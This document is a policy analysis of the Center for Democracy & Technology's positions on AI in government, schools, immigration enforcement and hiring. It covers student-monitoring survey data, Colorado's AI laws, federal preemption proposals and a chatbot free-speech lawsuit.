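Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists obstacles besides paperwork: staffing limits, a risk-averse culture, funding problems and low public trust. Good safeguards could help with trust, but they require staff, and a right to human review is worth little if an agency has nobody to do it. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an Agriculture Department technology official called human oversight "untenable" after the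 department's cuts.

### What CDT's school survey measured

CDT's evidence about public schools, which M-25-21 does not govern, comes largely from polling. Between June and August 2025, Laird and colleagues surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12, and 1,018 parents of children in grades 6 to 12. They ran the surveys online and used quotas and weights to match the samples to the national populations.

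In the 2024-25 school year, 85% of teachers had used AI for at least one of a list of school tasks, such as developing lessons or grading. Among students, 86% had used AI, but that figure includes personal use, and only half had used it for school.

The survey also found that teachers who used AI in more ways reported more problems. Of those who used it in seven or more of the listed ways, 28% said their school had suffered a large data breach, compared with 18% of those who used it in two or fewer. This does not show that AI caused the breaches. A large school district may buy more software and attract more hackers, and a teacher who follows technology closely may be more likely to hear about a breach.

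Some uses of AI directly affect students' legal rights. Federal law entitles eligible children with disabilities to an individualized education program, a plan for their particular needs. Givens told Congress that 57% of licensed special education teachers had used AI to develop these programs or similar accommodation plans, and 15% had used it to write an entire program. She questioned whether such a program is truly individualized. Most students with these plans, and their parents, still thought using AI to develop them was a good idea.

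In the survey, 72% of parents and 43% of teachers agreed that parents should be able to opt their child out of classroom AI tools before teachers use them.

### Monitoring students

Student activity monitoring software scans students' browsing, messages and documents and reports what it flags. Among teachers, 89% said their school monitored students, but only half of parents said so. Among the 716 teachers at monitored schools, 39% said monitoring continued outside school hours, and 29% said it covered students' personal devices.

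Givens described this software as AI-powered. The survey used a broader definition that did not mention AI and included tracking when a student logs in. The 89% figure therefore doesn't show that nine in ten schools use AI to read students' messages.

Most worryingly, a quarter of surveyed teachers at monitored schools said law enforcement had contacted a student "due to something the school's student activity monitoring saw that student doing online". Six percent said immigration enforcement had done so, and 51% said a student had got in trouble.

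Givens reported these as the shares of teachers who "know of" such a student, not the shares of students affected. For example, 100 monitored schools might each have 50 teachers and 800 students. If police contacted one student at each of 25 schools and every teacher there heard about it, 25% of teachers would answer yes, although police had contacted only 25 of 80,000 students. Teachers could also miss cases, especially if the police went to a student's home at night.

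The answers suggest that police contact after monitoring occurs at more than a few schools. They can't show what happened next, because "law enforcement" included police officers stationed at schools, and a contact could mean anything from a welfare check to an arrest. The immigration figure is less certain because it rests on about 43 teachers. Its margin of sampling error is nearly two percentage points either way, and a few mistaken answers would change it noticeably.

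Schools present monitoring as a safety measure. Without it, adults might not see a suicide note or threat that a student types on a school laptop late at night. Preventing even one death could justify many unnecessary conversations. Most parents (63%) and students (57%) told CDT they were comfortable with monitoring. The Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools that receive certain federal internet subsidies to monitor minors' online activity, but does not require them to track identifiable students.

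CDT replies that schools often use the software for discipline. In its earlier research, about half of students at monitored schools said they held back their true thoughts online because of the monitoring. In 2022, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. In 2023 interviews, several parents said alerts had brought in the police outside school hours over online activity that turned out to be permissible. Givens also cited a finding that only 31% of teachers at monitored schools had received guidance on using the systems privately and securely.

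This evidence shows that the software does harm, but CDT's surveys didn't measure how often its alerts prevented harm. A fair test would need to track what happens after alerts, including false alarms, and compare the results with those at similar schools without the software. CDT asks schools to train staff, involve parents and follow existing privacy and civil rights laws. It also wants vendors to disclose more, as set out in its transparency rubric for education products.

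### Police and immigration surveillance

Schools also hold records that immigration authorities may want. In CDT's survey, 17% of teachers said their school or district had shared information such as grades, attendance or discipline records with immigration enforcement. Families can't easily withhold this information if they want their children to attend public school.

CDT has raised the same concern about benefits and tax records. Its *December U.S. Newsletter* (2025) warned of "dangerous misuse" of data from SAVE, a federal database that helps officials check whether immigrants and naturalized citizens qualify for benefits. Earlier that year, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made an agreement with the IRS to share data about people suspected of being in the country illegally. In Axios' *DHS crashes into Trump's AI in government roadmap* (2025), Anex-Ries said that M-25-21's protections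 for AI in immigration were "largely missing" from the agreement. The agreement required disclosure to the IRS's safeguards office when AI used the tax data, but gave no details.

The scale of enforcement makes mistakes more harmful. According to Lawfare, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has hired 13 companies to use commercial data and AI to locate people, and each may receive up to 50,000 cases a month. Immigration agents also use Mobile Fortify, an app that compares a photograph of someone's face with a database to confirm who they are.

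Even a very low error rate can produce false matches in a large database. If the database holds 10 million faces and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a single search would produce ten false matches on average. Raising the threshold for a match would reduce that number, but the app would also miss more people who are in the database. An agent who trusts a false match may detain someone before that person can object.

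M-25-21 treats facial recognition in law enforcement as high-impact by default, so DHS should have tested and assessed the app by the April 2026 deadline. FedScoop found no updated DHS inventory that would show whether it had. Anex-Ries said that without such measures, some of the government's riskiest tools operate "without real oversight". He argued for safeguards and did not call for a ban on facial recognition.

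The case for the app is that agents need to know whom they have stopped. People may give false names, and a quick, accurate match could spare someone a longer detention while agents check paper records. Publishing too much about an investigative tool could also help people evade it, which is a reason to keep some operational details secret. But neither argument explains why an agency couldn't release error rates or confirm that a review took place. *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026), from the University of Michigan policy program STPP, describes an April 2026 reply to a lawmaker's letter. The reply acknowledged a "specific tool" but did not include the requested documents on oversight or safeguards.

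CDT also doubts that AI companies can prevent government surveillance through their contracts. The issue arose in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on the use of Anthropic's models. In Tech Policy Press' *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Samir Jain, CDT's vice president of policy, warned that current law could allow AI-enabled mass surveillance regardless of a contract's terms. In March, the ACLU and CDT (2026) asked a federal appeals court for permission to file a brief in the resulting case. An agency that objects to one company's terms may be able to switch to another supplier, but a law could still bind it.

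## CDT's positions on state and federal AI laws

CDT also sees legislation as a way to protect workers. In her January 2026 testimony, Givens set out four rules that lawmakers could impose on employers. An employer could use AI in an employment decision only if the tool clearly measured whether someone could perform, or was performing, the essential functions of the job. The employer would have to tell workers which decisions the tool informs, what data about them it analyzes, how that data affects the result, and how to get a disability accommodation. It would also have to explain the basis for any adverse decision. Before and during the tool's use, independent auditors would have to assess its validity, its risks to civil rights, privacy and safety, and the alternatives to it.

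The first rule goes further than disparate-impact law, which can allow a useless personality game if every group passes it equally often. CDT's rule would forbid the game, and would require a level of proof that few employers could provide for an ordinary interview. A small company that couldn't afford to validate a tool might return to informal interviews, whose biases are no easier to prove.

Givens also wants protection for people who already have jobs. Employers use automated systems to track workers' locations, keystrokes and breaks, and sometimes to assign tasks or trigger discipline. She warned that these systems can push people to work at an unsafe pace and can disadvantage older, disabled or pregnant workers who need more breaks. She supported two bills that would restrict the data employers may use, the federal Stop Spying Bosses Act and New York's Bossware and Oppressive Technologies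 Act.

Givens's evidence that workers want such rules is a 2025 deliberative poll on workplace surveillance by CDT, Coworker.org and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In a deliberative poll, participants typically answer the same questionnaire before and after they read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. Givens reported that participants strongly supported making employers disclose what surveillance data they use and why. Participants also supported limits on location tracking and on productivity monitoring that can harm workers' health.

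She gave no percentages or sample size, so her account doesn't show how large the majorities were or whether the discussion changed anyone's mind. Because the poll was about surveillance, it is better evidence for disclosing monitoring than for auditing hiring tools.

### The No Robot Bosses Act and Colorado's two laws

Givens told Congress that several recent proposals were more effective than New York City's audit law. One was the No Robot Bosses Act (H.R. 6371), a federal bill that Congress has not passed. It would require employers to make specific disclosures to workers, validate their automated decision systems, and test them for compliance with civil rights laws. The validation and testing requirements cover much of CDT's first and fourth rules.

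Another was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the first broad state law on AI in consequential decisions. It never took effect. Legislators delayed it, and on May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

| Safeguard | 2024 AI Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Job-related criteria | No direct rule, but a duty of reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination | No rule; existing discrimination law still applies |
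| Notice | Before the decision | Before the decision; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation | Principal reasons for an adverse decision | Description of the decision and the technology's role, within 30 days |
| Assessment | Yearly impact assessment, which the company using the tool could do itself | None |
| Correction and review | Correction of data; appeal with human review if technically feasible | Correction of data; human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

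By CDT's standards, losing impact assessments is the largest change. A rejected applicant will be able to learn that software ranked her, but no one will have to check whether it ranks women lower than men. Even the 2024 Act did not fully meet CDT's fourth rule, because it let a company assess its own use of a tool.

The right to an explanation is also narrower. Under SB 26-189, an employer might tell an applicant that software ranked the candidates and the company interviewed the top 20. This describes the technology's role but doesn't tell her that a gap in her employment lowered her score. The attorney general must adopt rules on these disclosures by January 1, 2027, which could require more detail.

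In other respects, the new law is fairly strong. It covers any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. Employers can't avoid it by giving other factors more weight, as they can with New York City's law. A human reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and can't simply default to the software's output. The law also voids most contract terms that would make an employer pay for a vendor's discrimination or a vendor pay for an employer's.

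Enforcement may be weaker. Only the attorney general can enforce these requirements, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix a violation. For the 2026-27 fiscal year, the legislature appropriated $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, by Levi and Ghaemmaghami, puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

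We found no CDT comment on the replacement. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC, another privacy group, criticizes the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements" and the exemptions for many industries. A coalition of labor and progressive groups was more favorable, calling itself "cautiously optimistic" about the compromise, according to News From The States' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law*.

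Businesses had called the 2024 Act unworkable and said it would burden small companies most. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry feared companies would avoid Colorado. The Act exempted many employers with fewer than 50 workers from impact assessments, which partly answers the complaint about small companies.

According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), Polis signed the 2024 Act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it. On the day he signed its replacement, he also signed a law on reviewing state regulations, and said of that second law that he wanted "the minimum amount of regulation to achieve the best outcome". Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the AI legislation, said in CBS News's *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that he had been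 "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time.

In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI also sued the state, arguing that the 2024 Act violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. Because the Act never took effect, neither its supporters nor its opponents can show what the assessments would have uncovered or cost.

### The dispute over preemption

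The Justice Department's intervention was part of a wider dispute about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Suppose Congress required employers to tell applicants about AI screening, and a state also required an independent audit. If the federal law set only a minimum standard, employers in that state would have to do both. If it barred states from requiring more, they would only have to tell applicants. Congress can also preempt state laws without creating any federal duty in their place.

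In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws. A later Senate version required states to accept the moratorium to receive certain funds from BEAD, a federal program that helps pay for broadband networks. In *CDT Continues to Oppose Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) said there was "no acceptable version" of a moratorium. CDT's Eric Null objected that states would have to choose between connecting communities to the internet and protecting residents from AI harms. CDT's main argument was that Congress had not enacted comprehensive protections of its own, so people would lose state protections with nothing to replace them. It also warned that the moratorium could stop states from enforcing civil rights laws.

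The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some BEAD money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. The order specifically criticized Colorado's 2024 Act, which Givens praised to Congress a month later.

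In a legislative framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A search found no CDT statement on the framework.

### The case for one national standard

Matt Schruers leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. At a debate on December 1, 2026, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he said some state requirements are in tension with each other. Online safety laws may require a company to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it can collect or keep to do so. States could also define AI products differently. He argued that the cost of handling such differences burdens small businesses most, and that some services might leave states where compliance is too difficult.

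In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that if Congress overrode state AI laws, federal finances would be about $600 billion better off over the period to 2035. About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on how much state laws slow adoption, which CCIA assumed and did not measure. Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

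According to Levi and Ghaemmaghami, President Trump argues that state rules on algorithmic discrimination threaten the country's competitive position in AI and improperly make developers consider race and sex.

Schruers's example is strongest where one law forbids what another requires. A national employer can usually comply with both Colorado's notice rule and New York City's audit rule, although doing so costs more than following one national rule. The extra cost is a reason to standardize forms and definitions, but not a reason to omit audits from the standard. CDT's reply is also incomplete, because the lack of federal protections is a good reason not to abolish state laws but doesn't show that every state law is worth its cost.

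### Would hiring rules survive the June 2026 draft?

CDT's argument was easiest to make against a moratorium that offered nothing in return. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that combined limits on state laws with federal requirements for developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that large developers of the most advanced models would have to publish safety frameworks and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

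These federal duties mainly concern catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. They would not help a rejected job applicant, so CDT's objection would still apply to hiring if the draft also removed state hiring rules.

Several analyses suggest that it would not. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft exempts laws of general applicability and laws on the deployment or use of AI. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* finds that the draft largely preserves state authority over deployment. State civil rights laws, which apply to employers whether or not they use AI, appear safe.

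Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reads the draft differently. The draft defines development to include training a model, fine-tuning it, and deciding before deployment whether it meets safety or capability thresholds. Bullock expects courts to look at a state law's practical effect, even if the law is written to regulate only deployment. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's limits on selling meat from certain pigs because the limits effectively controlled how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law regulated. On this view, a state rule is probably preempted if companies can realistically comply only by changing how they develop a model. Bullock thinks the draft would "almost certainly" preempt SB 26-189.

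The answer could differ between parts of that law. An employer can notify applicants, describe a tool's role in a rejection and arrange a human review without changing the model, so those duties should survive even under Bullock's test. The duties on developers are more likely to be preempted. SB 26-189 requires them to tell employers what categories of data they used to train a tool, and Trahan's office has said the draft would preempt a California law requiring public summaries of training data. Losing the developer duties would also weaken the employer duties, because employers have to disclose some details only if the developer has supplied them.

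CDT's demand for an independent assessment before use would be harder to protect. A state law that made vendors test hiring models before selling them would look much like regulation of development. The state could instead require each employer to commission an assessment before adopting a tool. That requirement would be more likely to survive, since an employer that buys a finished product is not its developer. But an employer that fine-tunes a model on its own hiring records might count as a developer. Hundreds of employers could also pay to assess the same product.

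A rule that would survive in court might still go unenforced. In Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a coalition warned that companies would claim that nearly any state AI law regulates development. A state attorney general with a small budget might then avoid bringing cases. Colorado's appropriation makes this a serious concern. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) dates the coalition's letter to June 18. CDT is not among the listed signatories, and a search found no separate CDT statement on the draft.

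### After the November elections

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after elections that gave Democrats a majority in the next House, Trahan published a summary of a revised version. The revision would make the federal requirements a minimum, so that stronger state laws could remain in force. Broadband Breakfast noted that she had not released the full text as of late November.

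A federal floor would meet CDT's main objection from 2025, though a search found no CDT statement on this bill. It wouldn't satisfy everyone in the industry, since companies would still face different requirements in different states. At the December debate, Schruers called for a "harmonized national approach". Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

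CDT has studied the independence of audits in other settings, and the same problem arises with audits of advanced models. An Illinois law requires developers of such models to undergo outside audits, but the companies choose and pay their auditors. Bullock warns that auditors may compete to be the least troublesome. The June draft would have allowed a federal agency to license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. These powers could make the audits more independent by Bogen's criteria, but this inference is not a CDT endorsement of either measure. Bullock also found it unclear whether a company would have to act on an auditor's recommendations.

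### Chatbots, children and free expression

CDT's commitment to civil liberties can also make it wary of regulation, especially regulation of what chatbots may say. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbot, died by suicide. In 2025, CDT and the Electronic Frontier Foundation urged the federal court to allow an early appeal on the case's First Amendment questions. They argued that courts should consider users' right to receive chatbot outputs, and that ignoring that right would invite government interference with how people create, seek and share information.

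CDT takes this position even though it recognizes that chatbots can cause harm. In its school survey, 42% of students said they or a friend had used AI for mental health support, and 19% said they or a friend had used it for a romantic relationship. Givens called these findings urgent and noted that only about one in ten teachers had received guidance on what to do if a student's AI use seemed harmful. But if chatbot outputs receive full First Amendment protection, a state will usually need a very strong justification to restrict their content. Critics can reply that companies design and sell chatbots and should be held responsible for dangerous designs, as the makers of other products would be.

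CDT objected on privacy grounds to another child-safety measure, the STOP CSAM Act of 2025, a federal bill against child sexual abuse material online. It argued that the bill would undermine the tools that keep children's own communications secure. CDT and more than 20 other organizations asked Congress for targeted measures that would not compromise the privacy and security of all users.

These concerns complicate CDT's defense of state authority. A state with the power to require audits of hiring software could also require chatbots to verify every user's age, which might mean collecting identity documents from adults and children. CDT could oppose such a law while still defending the state's power to pass it.
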